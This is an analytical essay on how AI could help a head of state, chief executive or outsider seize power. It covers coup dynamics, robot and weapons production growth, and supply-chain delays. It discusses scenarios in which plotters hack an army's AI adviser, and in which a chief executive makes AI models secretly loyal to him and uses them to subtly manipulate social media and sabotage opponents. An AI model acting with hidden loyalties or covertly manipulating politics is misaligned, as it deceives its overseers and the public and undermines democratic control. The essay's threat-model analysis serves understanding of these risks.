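If joining a failed coup would be nine times as bad for an officer as resisting a successful one, he joins only if he thinks the coup has more than a 90% chance of success. If the plotters can make resistance equally dangerous, the threshold falls to 50%. Since every officer makes a similar calculation and watches the others, a small change in what they all expect can lead most of an army to switch sides in a few hours.

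Singh's cases support part of Forethought's claim. In Ghana in 1967, a lieutenant with about 120 men seized the radio station and nearly overthrew the government. Large forces have also failed. The plotters who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they looked hesitant on television while Boris Yeltsin publicly defied them, and their coup collapsed within three days. Singh also found that senior officers succeed more often than junior ones, partly because they can call meetings and speak for the army. So a few battalions can be enough, but mostly for someone other soldiers believe can win.

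AI could help a plotter most by changing what officers expect. In one Forethought scenario, most of an army takes advice from the same AI system, and plotters hack it so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support. This would be more convincing than a radio announcement because it would come from an adviser each officer already trusted. But in general, easy forgery might have the opposite effect, because officers who know that AI can fake a general's voice may ignore broadcasts and wait until they can speak to someone they know.

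A plotter could count on robots from the start, because they would not waver. But soldiers often stand aside because they don't want to shoot their comrades, and they would not have that reason if they faced a company's machines. A small robot force might therefore meet more resistance than a small human one. If machines replaced nearly all soldiers, the remaining officers' expectations would hardly matter, and the outcome would depend on whom the machines obeyed.

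### A quiet takeover by a chief executive

Alex Kastner's 2025 scenario for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes how the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, takes control without a coup. OpenBrain has the world's best AI, and more people come to rely on it at each stage.

| Period | What happens | Who now relies on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | AI does most of OpenBrain's research, and the chief executive has a private copy that refuses nothing | The company |
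| August 2027 | He has it make the next models secretly loyal to him | The company's security staff, who use AI to monitor AI |
| Rest of 2027 | The president creates an oversight committee, and the chief executive loses his special access | The committee, which takes the AI's advice |
| Early 2028 | The government merges rival projects into OpenBrain's, citing competition with China | The government, which has no other supplier |
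| Late 2028 | The AI helps to design weapons and run social media, and an ally of the chief executive wins the presidency | The armed forces and the public |
| Afterwards | The chief executive replaces the president's advisers and makes the real decisions | The president |

The chief executive gets much of his power from people who think they are restraining him or defending the country. The president uses emergency powers to remove the chief executive's competitors. The chief executive needs direct help only from a few employees, who believe they are assisting an investigation into spies.

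The scenario assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. It also assumes that OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals and that its chief executive wants power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the assumptions about goals are in tension. Under them, the chief executive couldn't reliably tell a loyal AI from one that was only pretending to serve him, which might deter a cautious person.

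Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over, though these are personal guesses. They also think a sufficiently worried government could prevent it, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from accidentally developing bad goals. In the story, the chief executive can take the decisive step only because he can use an unmonitored AI and nobody supervises him.

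### How far could subtle manipulation go?

A sceptical reader doubted the later stages, in which the AI slightly favours the chief executive on social media and slightly sabotages his opponents. The reader thought such subtle measures could hardly raise his odds of ruling more than tenfold, because powerful people already push hard for their own candidates and would notice if something moved the result much further. The reader compared the AI with TikTok, which reached an enormous audience but, in the reader's view, could never have put a strongly pro-Beijing candidate in power.

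The effect of a tenfold increase in the odds depends on a person's starting chance. A 0.01% chance of ruling would rise to about 0.1%, a 1% chance to about 9%, and a 10% chance to about 53%. So even if the sceptic is right, subtle manipulation could be decisive for a famous chief executive with friends in government, while an unknown outsider would remain very unlikely to succeed.

Kastner replied that the AI would know what each important person wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them, which no social media company has managed. Another defender argued that millions of copies of the AI would not need to be far better than the best human politicians. The sceptic conceded that the plan would probably work if the AI were wildly superhuman at politics, as *AI 2027* assumes. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how good at politics the AI would be. The persuasion experiments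 do not settle this, because they measured changes in ordinary people's opinions, while Kastner's story depends on particular officials making particular decisions.

### What each controller still has to win

A head of state has the least need to win over the state and the armed forces because he already has the office, the budget and formal command. He still has to remove the limits on these powers and get developers to supply the AI on his terms. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that one company may refuse and that he may then find another.

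A chief executive has to turn a commercial relationship with the government into political power. His best options are the government's dependence on his AI and secret loyalties. Both take time, because the government must first adopt his AI widely and lose its alternatives. Until then, he is vulnerable to an order like the one that shut down Fable 5.

An outsider needs the state's support most but has the fewest ways to win it. He can't sell a stolen AI to a defence ministry, since any serious buyer would ask where it came from. He could give money to a politician or become a valued adviser by having the AI write his advice. But a politician who won would control the police and could drop him, unless the new government had come to rely on help that only he could provide. He could also stand for office himself, but that usually takes years and exposes his past and finances to public scrutiny.

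## How fast could AI-run factories build robots and weapons?

A controller who can't win over enough soldiers could try to replace them with robots, but the world makes very few robots that could do the work of a soldier or a factory worker. How quickly production could grow depends largely on whether robots can help build more robots.

If robots can build more robots, each batch adds to the workforce that makes the next. This could lead to an industrial explosion, meaning fast, accelerating growth in physical production. Researchers usually measure its speed by the doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots, factories or other physical capital takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots take over the physical work, including making robots. Eventually, atomic-scale machines build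 things faster than any ordinary factory could.

They expect all this to start later than a software intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas a company that perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions of them. The efficiency of robot technology also improves more slowly, doubling perhaps every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms. A controller might therefore have superhuman AI for some time before he had many robots for it to operate.

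### AI-directed human labour

The first stage needs hardly any new machinery. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would monitor them, advise each one in real time and reorganise the factory based on what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors.

| Source of the gain | Basis for the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | In mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average | 2 |
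| Better-run organisations | Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive | 3 |
| More manual workers | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work | 2 |

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to about ten. A forum version suggests that physical output could rise about tenfold within a few years.

Tenfold looks high. The best firms are better partly because they employ better workers, so the first two factors overlap. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, is more cautious about the gap between firms. By his figures, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more from its inputs than an average one, and AI could close only about a third of such differences. That would raise an average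 factory's output by about 17%, compared with the 200% that Davidson and Hadshar allow. Extra workers also need extra machines, materials and electricity, which good advice doesn't supply.

The controller still depends on his workers at this stage. This stage would mainly help a head of state or chief executive who already has factories and staff, perhaps by getting the first robot factories built sooner.

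### Robots that make robots

In the second stage, a group of factories would together make every part of every machine they used, including the machines that made the parts. No single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because people designed today's tools and workplaces for human bodies, but later ones could take whatever shape suited the job.

The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since 2001, and its plant can run unattended for up to 30 days. But Fanuc buys its chips, metal and electricity from businesses that employ people. To remove human labour altogether, a controller would have to automate those suppliers too, and their suppliers in turn.

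The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour.

One estimate compares what manufacturers produce with what they own. American manufacturers have about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year. The paper gives both figures in billions instead of trillions, which must be a mistake. Hotels and other accommodation alone had $579 billion of fixed assets in 2022, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, and manufacturing corporations had $1.17 trillion of plant and equipment in late 2000, according to FRED's *Quarterly Financial Report*.

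If manufacturers could turn all the value they add into new factories and machines, they would need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to build a second set. But the first new factories could start producing before the whole set was complete, so capital would compound at 48% a year and double in about 1.4 years. Running factories day and night would shorten the doubling time further. Replacing worn-out equipment and building the mines and power stations that manufacturers rely on would lengthen it.

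The other method starts from what a robot could earn. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year repays its price in five months. But making another robot takes a building, machine tools and materials as well as labour, and paying for those lengthens the doubling time. The calculation also values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots flooded the labour market.

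Both methods are imprecise, and the paper's results differ somewhat. The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the final estimate in the appendix is a few years. According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Doubling in a year or two would therefore be fast but not unheard of for a single product, though it would be unheard of for an economy.

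### Counting what every industry needs

Binder's estimate uses much more detailed data. Input-output tables list what each industry buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity used to make steel. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he combined American tables covering 398 industries with figures for the buildings and equipment each industry uses. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and all the output went into expanding production.

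An economy with only one industry shows how the method works. Let a be the share of output that production itself uses up, including the replacement of worn-out equipment. Let k be the capital it takes to produce one dollar's worth of output a year. The remaining share, 1 − a, can go into new capital, so the growth rate is

g = (1 − a) / k

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4 and k is 0.9. Out of each dollar of output, 60 cents is left to invest, and every 90 cents invested adds a dollar to yearly output. The economy therefore grows at a rate of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67 a year. At that rate it doubles in 0.693/0.67 years, or about 12.5 months.

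The full model replaces a and k with large tables, because steel, machinery and electricity are each needed to make the others, and it accounts for wear separately. It then calculates the mix of industries that lets everything grow at the same rate without shortages. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest such rate. Binder's results below are for factories that run around the clock with pauses for maintenance, and each row adds another factor that slows growth to those in the row above.

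| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The robots and computers that replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch away from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The need for robots and computers barely slows growth, because they are cheap compared with the buildings and machinery that production already needs. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server can do the mental work of more than a hundred workers. The second assumption is uncertain, since plausible estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain vary by a factor of 10,000. But even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing power, the 11 months in the table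 would rise to only about 18.

Consumption slows growth more than anything else in the table, and how much people consume is partly a political choice, so a ruler who could hold down living standards would have more to invest. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* wondered who would want so many goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. Another reader replied that an arms race can absorb any amount of production. Someone who wants to rule by force would have the same open-ended demand for weapons.

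### What if some jobs still need people?

Binder's figures show how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not whether anyone will be able to automate one. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are among those who expect slower growth. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) models production as a set of tasks. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they do, while people improve slowly at theirs, so the tasks that still need people limit how fast total output grows.

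Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because those replaced by machines at the other 19 tasks could move to that one. By then, he thinks, AI would probably have learned to do the last task too. This argument is good if most people can learn the remaining task, but if it takes ten years of training or a rare skill, most displaced workers can't help and the shortage comes much earlier. AI that met Forethought's definition of superhuman would leave few such tasks, since the definition includes robots that fully replace manual labourers, but a controller with excellent software and no such robots could still run into many of them.

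### Why the first doubling is the slowest

An economy that doubled every year would devote much more of its output to machinery and metals than today's does. In the fastest-growing mix that Binder found, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the American economy now, and basic metals make up nearly 7%, compared with 0.6%. Today's factories mostly make things for people to use, and few make the machines that a new factory needs.

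The first doubling would therefore take several years. Binder modelled the change and found that electricity generation, one of the slowest sectors to expand, would double in about four years and then again in another two. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He assumes that AI can already do all human work at the start, so these estimates don't include the time needed to develop that AI.

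A controller's company could grow much faster than the national economy if it outbid other customers for steel and machine tools from existing suppliers. If it began with $100 billion of automated factories and doubled them every year, it would have $3.2 trillion worth after five years, more than half of what all American manufacturers own now. After one year it would have only $200 billion worth, so a controller in a hurry would gain much less from self-replicating factories than one who could wait.

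Rivals with similar AI would want the same machine tools. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction at first, which would help the controllers with the most money.

### Experience curves

The estimates so far mostly assume that factories work as they do today. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what would change if managers used only existing or historical technology but chose methods to suit cheap robot labour. Factories would no longer need offices and canteens. They could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year. Some older methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers might be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five, because it needs much less machinery. Binder's central estimate is that such an economy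 would double every four to eight months.

Manufacturers also get better with practice. An experience curve shows how much a product's cost falls each time total production doubles. If robots and their factories become half as expensive to make, the same effort builds twice as many, so their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy curve for robots, so they looked at other industries. Halving the cost took between one and two and a half doublings of total production in electronic hardware, between two and ten in the energy industries, and about three in the economy as a whole. They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

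The table shows how this range affects the time needed for ten doublings, assuming the first takes a year and each later one is shorter than the one before by the same proportion. Ten doublings multiply the stock of robots about a thousandfold.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| No learning at all | 10 years |

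Even slow learning saves years, but most of the saving comes in the later doublings. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first thousandfold increase takes 4.4 years, including 1.8 years for the first two doublings.

Robot production may also improve more slowly than the table suggests. The total number of humanoids ever built can double easily because there are so few, but each contains steel, motors and batteries, which manufacturers have already made in enormous quantities. Doubling the total amount of steel ever made takes decades, so practice won't lower its cost quickly. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one type of capital with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest if nothing can replace it. Superhuman AI might find improvements without so much practice, but historical curves can't show how many.

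### Doubling in weeks

The third stage, nanotechnology, is the most speculative. Small things are usually quicker to build than large ones, so designers who wanted faster growth would keep making their machines smaller. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate roughly how fast such machines could multiply. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to be a good model for machines that would have to rebuild a whole economy. In ideal conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains and can respond to their surroundings. Davidson and Hadshar argue that since evolution has produced animals that multiply this fast, engineers might eventually match them.

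The comparison shows that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but not that such things could make a power station or a computer chip. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes this point about algae, which can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, keep a large solid shape or move energy over long distances.

Davidson and Hadshar support the biological comparison with a second calculation. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far, and they extend experience curves over that increase. The cautious version gives a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours and the aggressive one less than a second. Nothing can build a factory in a second, so at least one of these curves must fail long before robots reach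 that number. The calculation therefore adds little to the evidence from fruit flies and rats.

Binder's fourth part gives firmer grounds for very short doubling times, at least for energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than about 10% a day. Today's solar power takes about 1.6 years to generate all the energy that goes into it. Binder sketches a much lighter system, designed to last one year instead of 25, that would take about ten days, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. Once he includes the factories that make it and the delays in supplying them, the system could double about every 16 days.

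That system depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on robots to install it. Binder also leaves open whether chips, vehicles and robots could keep up, since they need much longer supply chains than solar panels do. Doubling in weeks therefore looks physically possible for some of an economy's most important parts, but nobody has shown this for all of them together. Several slower doublings would also have to come first, and a controller may have won or lost by then.

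### Robots and drones so far

Today's robot industry is tiny compared with the one in these models. The market researcher Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them from Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Unitree. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, but most are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a fixed set of movements.

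Basic humanoids are already cheap. According to Binder, Unitree charges about $13,500 for the child-sized G1, and Tesla reportedly hopes to bring the adult-sized Optimus down to $20,000. In his technical series, he puts the price of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. He expects mass production to bring the price below $100,000, since a humanoid uses much the same materials and parts as a car.

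Humanoid robots can still do only limited work without help. The American company Figure said that its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but that was one task in one place. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. The Chinese maker UBTech said its humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain jobs such as stacking boxes.

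Binder argues that software is the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for more than half a century, and people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. Machines can already do skilled physical work when they are controlled well enough, so an AI that could control them that well would make existing hardware much more useful. The argument is convincing for strength and precision, but less so for hands, which still have trouble with small or soft objects, and for batteries, which last only a few hours.

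Drone production is much further along. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, at roughly $500 each. Ukrainian officials said monthly output had grown from about 20,000 to 200,000 in around a year, doubling about every three and a half months. Human workers did this without an industrial explosion, by assembling parts that the electronics industry already made in bulk, largely in China. The American army was buying only about 50,000 drones a year in late 2025 and wanted at least a million within two or three years.

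The Ukrainian figures are probably the best available guide to the early part of a build-up. They show that output of a simple weapon can grow much faster than the economy that produces it, as long as its parts are ordinary and someone will sell them. They also show that a country that relies on imported motors and chips needs the exporter's permission.

### Civilian factories as a source of weapons

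A controller could build up civilian industry first and convert it to military use later. American carmakers made about three million cars in 1941 and only 139 during the rest of the war, because they had switched to aircraft, tanks and engines. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan eventually finished a bomber every hour, but reaching that rate took about three years from the start of construction, even though the government paid for the plant and its purpose was public.

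AI could shorten such a conversion by redesigning products and planning production, and robots are easier to switch to new tasks than specialised machines. Some products hardly need converting. Small drones use many of the same components whether they carry cameras or weapons, and a general-purpose robot that can work in a warehouse can also guard a building. The difference is mostly software, which the controller could change in a day.

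Other weapons, such as explosives, armour, missiles and fighter aircraft, have no civilian equivalent. They need their own materials and factories, many of which governments license and inspect. A company with millions of delivery robots would have a large workforce that could be made to obey one person, but it would still lack an air force.

Governments funded early input-output research partly to learn how quickly industry could switch to making weapons. Binder argues that a state that owned this kind of automated industry could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon. It would need no workers to make the weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. He thinks this would also weaken citizens' power over their rulers, as oil revenue already does in some countries, because the state would no longer depend on its citizens for taxes or military service.

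### How much hardware is enough?

A coup would require far less than an economy that doubles every year. The table gives rough estimates of the robots needed for three tasks, assuming that one robot can replace one soldier. The first estimate takes "a few battalions" to mean 3,000 people. The last uses a ratio from James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, who found in 1995 that outside forces had needed about 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants to restore order in the most difficult cases.

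| Task | Robots | Cost at $30,000 each | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a few battalions | 3,000 | $90 million | $300 million |
| Match the number of active American troops | 1.3 million | $39 billion | $130 billion |
| Police a hostile population the size of America's | 6.8 million | $204 billion | $680 billion |

The true costs would be higher because these figures exclude weapons, vehicles, repairs and the factories. No robot now sold at any of these prices could replace a soldier.

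The gap between the first row and the others is more informative than the exact figures. At the 2025 rate, the world's humanoid makers would produce 3,000 robots in about three months. If their output doubled every year after 2025, they would need nearly six years to produce 1.3 million and about eight to produce 6.8 million. Converting car factories could be much quicker, and Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AI becoming able to do all human work.

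Which row applies depends on whether the rest of the army fights. If it stands aside, as in the coups that a few battalions won, a small number of machines in the right places might be enough. If it fights, even 1.3 million robots might lose, because they would face aircraft, missiles and armour that the controller had no time to build. Hardware and allies can partly replace each other, since the robots don't have to defeat units that agree to stay in their barracks.

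A head of state therefore needs the least new hardware. He mainly needs machines or software that can do the work of soldiers who might refuse orders, and he can order them openly as part of a defence programme. A chief executive could easily afford the first row of the table, and the second with investors' help, but he would have to start from civilian products and reach military strength last. An outsider with a few million dollars could buy dozens of robots. To own thousands he would need a company, and he would no longer be an outsider once that company could make millions of robots.

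## Which suppliers and delays could hold the building up?

A controller who wants his own robot factories has to order machine tools, put up buildings, connect electricity and get permission for all of it. Binder's model includes building and delivery delays, which lengthen the doubling time only from 12 months to 14. But the model uses industry-wide averages, and a single missing part can stop a factory that has everything else.

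### Delays that better thinking can shorten

How much superhuman AI would help depends on what causes the delay.

| Cause of delay | Examples | Could a better planner shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors and poor planning | Missing drawings, parts ordered too late | Yes, most of it |
| Experiments and testing | Flight tests, trial production runs | Partly |
| Physical work | Construction, curing concrete, shipping, mining | A little |
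| Permits and consent | Environmental permits, export licences, a supplier's agreement | Not by engineering |

Poor planning can cause long delays. When Ford agreed to build the B-24 bomber in 1941, drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many of them were inconsistent. Ford redid the whole set, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. A superhuman AI could probably do that redrawing in days.

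Experiments are harder to speed up. The economist Benjamin Jones, reviewing a 2021 report by Davidson on AI and economic growth, pointed out that any set of facts fits infinitely many theories, so scientists need new facts to choose between them. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas, it would have to wait for someone to build one. Kokotajlo expects much shorter waits. In an online exchange with Davidson in 2025, he suggested that superhuman AI could work out the theory first and then run only the most informative experiments, in thousands of rented laboratories at once. He put the chance that this could produce working nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%.

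Cleverness can do less to speed up physical work. Engineers usually specify the strength of concrete at 28 days, and a container ship takes two or three weeks to cross the Pacific. The International Energy Agency found that mines opened in the 2010s had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. These times still depend partly on choices, since some cements harden within hours and much of a mine's 16 years is spent on exploration, finance and permits.

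A made-up project shows how the four kinds of delay combine. Suppose a factory takes 36 months to build: 10 for design and replanning, 8 for testing, 12 for physical work and 6 for permits. Suppose also that AI makes design and replanning ten times as fast, testing twice as fast and physical work 1.2 times as fast, but doesn't speed up the permits. The project then takes 1 + 4 + 10 + 6, or 21 months. Making design and replanning instant would save only one more month.

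This assumes each step starts only when the one before it is finished. A good planner would order machines before the building was ready and test parts while the concrete set, so the gain could be larger. The total time still can't be shorter than the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order.

### The price of hurrying

Economists call the extra expense of building quickly an adjustment cost. A builder in a hurry pays overtime, outbids other customers for scarce machines and hires people who don't yet know the job. A common way to model this makes the extra cost rise with the square of the amount built:

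C = I + (φ/2) × I²/K

I is the value of the factories built in a year, K is the value of those the builder already owns, C is the total bill, and φ sets how much extra it costs to build quickly. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of factories and φ is 2. Adding $10 billion in a year costs $11 billion, adding $100 billion costs $200 billion, and adding $300 billion costs $1.2 trillion. The largest expansion is 30 times the size of the smallest but costs about 109 times as much.

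Nobody knows what φ would be for factories run by AI, but the Second World War gives some idea of where the extra cost comes from. American manufacturers started mass production before their designs were final, so they sent finished aircraft to "modification centres" for changes. These centres used a quarter to a half of all the labour that went into military aircraft. In one case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying an aircraft that had taken 9,000 hours to build. AI could have prevented some of these changes by finding faults earlier, but others responded to what pilots learned in combat.

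Delays also slow growth when money isn't scarce. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) model an economy in which spending turns into working factories only gradually. When solved for an economy that would otherwise double every year, their equations give a doubling time of about 18 months if the average delay is one year, and about two years if it is three. The three-year delay adds only about one year to the doubling time because new projects start while old ones are still under way.

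That is less comforting for a controller starting from nothing, because he has no earlier projects about to finish and has to wait out the whole first delay.

### From decision to output

That first delay varies enormously between real projects. The dates for the two chip plants, which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, are for volume production.

| Project | Decision | Output began | Months |
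|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus data centre, Memphis | Spring 2024 | Summer 2024 | About 4 |
| Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, Michigan | March 1941 | September 1942 | 18 |
| TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan | November 2021 | December 2024 | 37 |
| TSMC's first plant in Arizona | May 2020 | Late 2024 | About 54 |

Ford moved quickly at first. It broke ground at Willow Run five weeks after its first contract, according to the Ann Arbor District Library, and 900 people worked day and night on the critical tooling. But the bomber needed more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, as many as Ford would need for eight or nine changes of car model. The first B-24 flew from the site in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*, and the plant took well over another year to reach its full production rate.

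William Knudsen, the General Motors president who went to work on the government's mobilisation, had expected about this much delay. According to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*, he knew it would take 18 months to get machine tools in place and 18 more to reach peak output. AI would probably help more with the second period, when managers were training workers and correcting mistakes, than with the first, when factories were waiting for other factories to make their tools.

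The main shortage also kept changing. Aircraft makers first lacked buildings and machine tools, then materials, then workers. An AI could predict the next shortage and order early, which helps a lot. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, estimates that British and French money in 1939 and 1940 brought peak American aircraft production forward by as much as a year.

Later planners were no more optimistic. Acquisition Talk's *How long are lead times to surge military materiel?* (2020) reproduces an assessment, apparently from about 1980, that a new factory of any size needed three to five years to reach full production, and at least three even under full mobilisation. The wait for one military jet engine had grown from 19 months in 1978 to 41 months by the time of the assessment. Most of the increase probably came from queues for parts and materials, since the engine can't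 have become twice as hard to make so quickly.

Even the Colossus data centre, which was built in months, depended on an existing building and existing suppliers. Elon Musk's AI company xAI says it built the data centre, which began with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days and doubled it in another 92. xAI started with an empty appliance factory and bought chips that Nvidia had already designed and TSMC could already make. It also brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time. Environmental groups argued that xAI was running turbines without the permits it needed, and the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

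A controller may therefore need only months to assemble things that other people already make in quantity, but he needs years to create the capacity to make them. TSMC, which has more experience of building chip plants than anyone, took about 17 months longer to build its plant in Arizona than its plant in Kumamoto, and it blamed a shortage of skilled workers for part of the delay. The comparison isn't exact, because the Arizona plant makes more advanced chips.

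### The argument over ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. A controller who wanted many more advanced chips than the world now makes would need ASML's help or a substitute for it.

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this would matter. They imagined that OpenBrain, the leading company in the *AI 2027* scenario, had superhuman AI about six months before anyone else. Davidson argued that OpenBrain would grow fastest by using the knowledge, skills and machines of existing companies, and that these companies could demand a large share of the profits. If OpenBrain refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up.

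Kokotajlo thought OpenBrain could work around a supplier that refused to cooperate. It might buy ASML, steal its data, hire away its staff, or pay ASML's suppliers enough to work for OpenBrain instead. He thought OpenBrain could then build its own machines in less than six months. He also called ASML one of the best examples Davidson could have chosen, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing have many more suppliers, who would struggle to act together against OpenBrain.

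Davidson replied that ASML already guards against theft by keeping valuable information on offline machines and in its employees' heads. Its factories also contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, which even a much more efficient newcomer would need many months to replace. But he conceded that ASML would lose its best option if OpenBrain could stop anyone else from building superhuman AI for years, perhaps by sabotage. He called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

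Much depends on these assumptions. In a standard model of bargaining, each side gets what it could have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds.

| Situation | ASML alone could get | OpenBrain alone could get | ASML's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival will soon catch up, and ASML's machines are hard to copy | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| No rival will catch up | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| No rival will catch up, and OpenBrain can copy the machines quickly | 0 | 80 | 10 |

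The numbers are invented, but the first row is roughly Davidson's view and the last is roughly Kokotajlo's.

They also disagreed about whether ASML's share would be worth having. Davidson assumed that ASML could keep up by spending its money on AI and new technology. Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain would keep the best AI and the best machines for itself, and that money would be nearly worthless once OpenBrain's robot economy had outgrown everyone else's. If he is right, OpenBrain could agree to almost any price. But ASML's managers might reason the same way and ask instead for access to the AI or a say in how OpenBrain used it.

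Davidson is more convincing on speed. Kokotajlo's six-month timeline would require an AI to reproduce decades of practical knowledge, much of it held by specialist suppliers such as the German optics firm Zeiss, and to build the machines as well as design them. Buying ASML would also require the consent of the Dutch government, which can block foreign purchases of companies with sensitive technology. An American president would have more influence with that government than a chief executive would, since the Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure.

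However, ASML can't stop anyone from using chips that already exist. A chief executive with large data centres could run his AI for years without a new ASML machine, and a few thousand robots would need a tiny fraction of the world's chips. ASML has leverage over a controller who wants to outgrow the rest of the world, but little over one who wants to stage a coup.

### Waiting for memory and electricity

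AI companies have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, but they still have to wait for hardware. In October 2025 the South Korean company SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory chips it would make in 2026. Two months later its American competitor Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several important customers wanted. Micron's next American factory was not due to start production until 2027.

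Electricity was also short. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he might have chips sitting in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the local utility had warned in 2024 that large new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection. Companies that tried to generate their own power also faced long waits for equipment. By December 2025 GE Vernova, one of the main makers of gas turbines, had orders and reservations stretching into 2029.

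None of these customers was short of money. A higher bid can move one buyer up the queue only by moving another down, because the total supply can't grow until someone builds more factories. A rich controller could therefore probably get enough memory and power for one urgent project, but couldn't make a whole industry grow tenfold this way.

Better planning can sometimes reveal overlooked capacity. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption when the grid was busiest. An AI company could write software to make those cuts, but it would still need each utility to agree to connect it on those terms.

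### Advice and laboratory work

Until robots improve, an AI has to rely on people for physical work, and following good advice takes skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well beginners could do it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on virus research. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best AI models of the time, with some safety filters switched off.

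Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, specialists and expert forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

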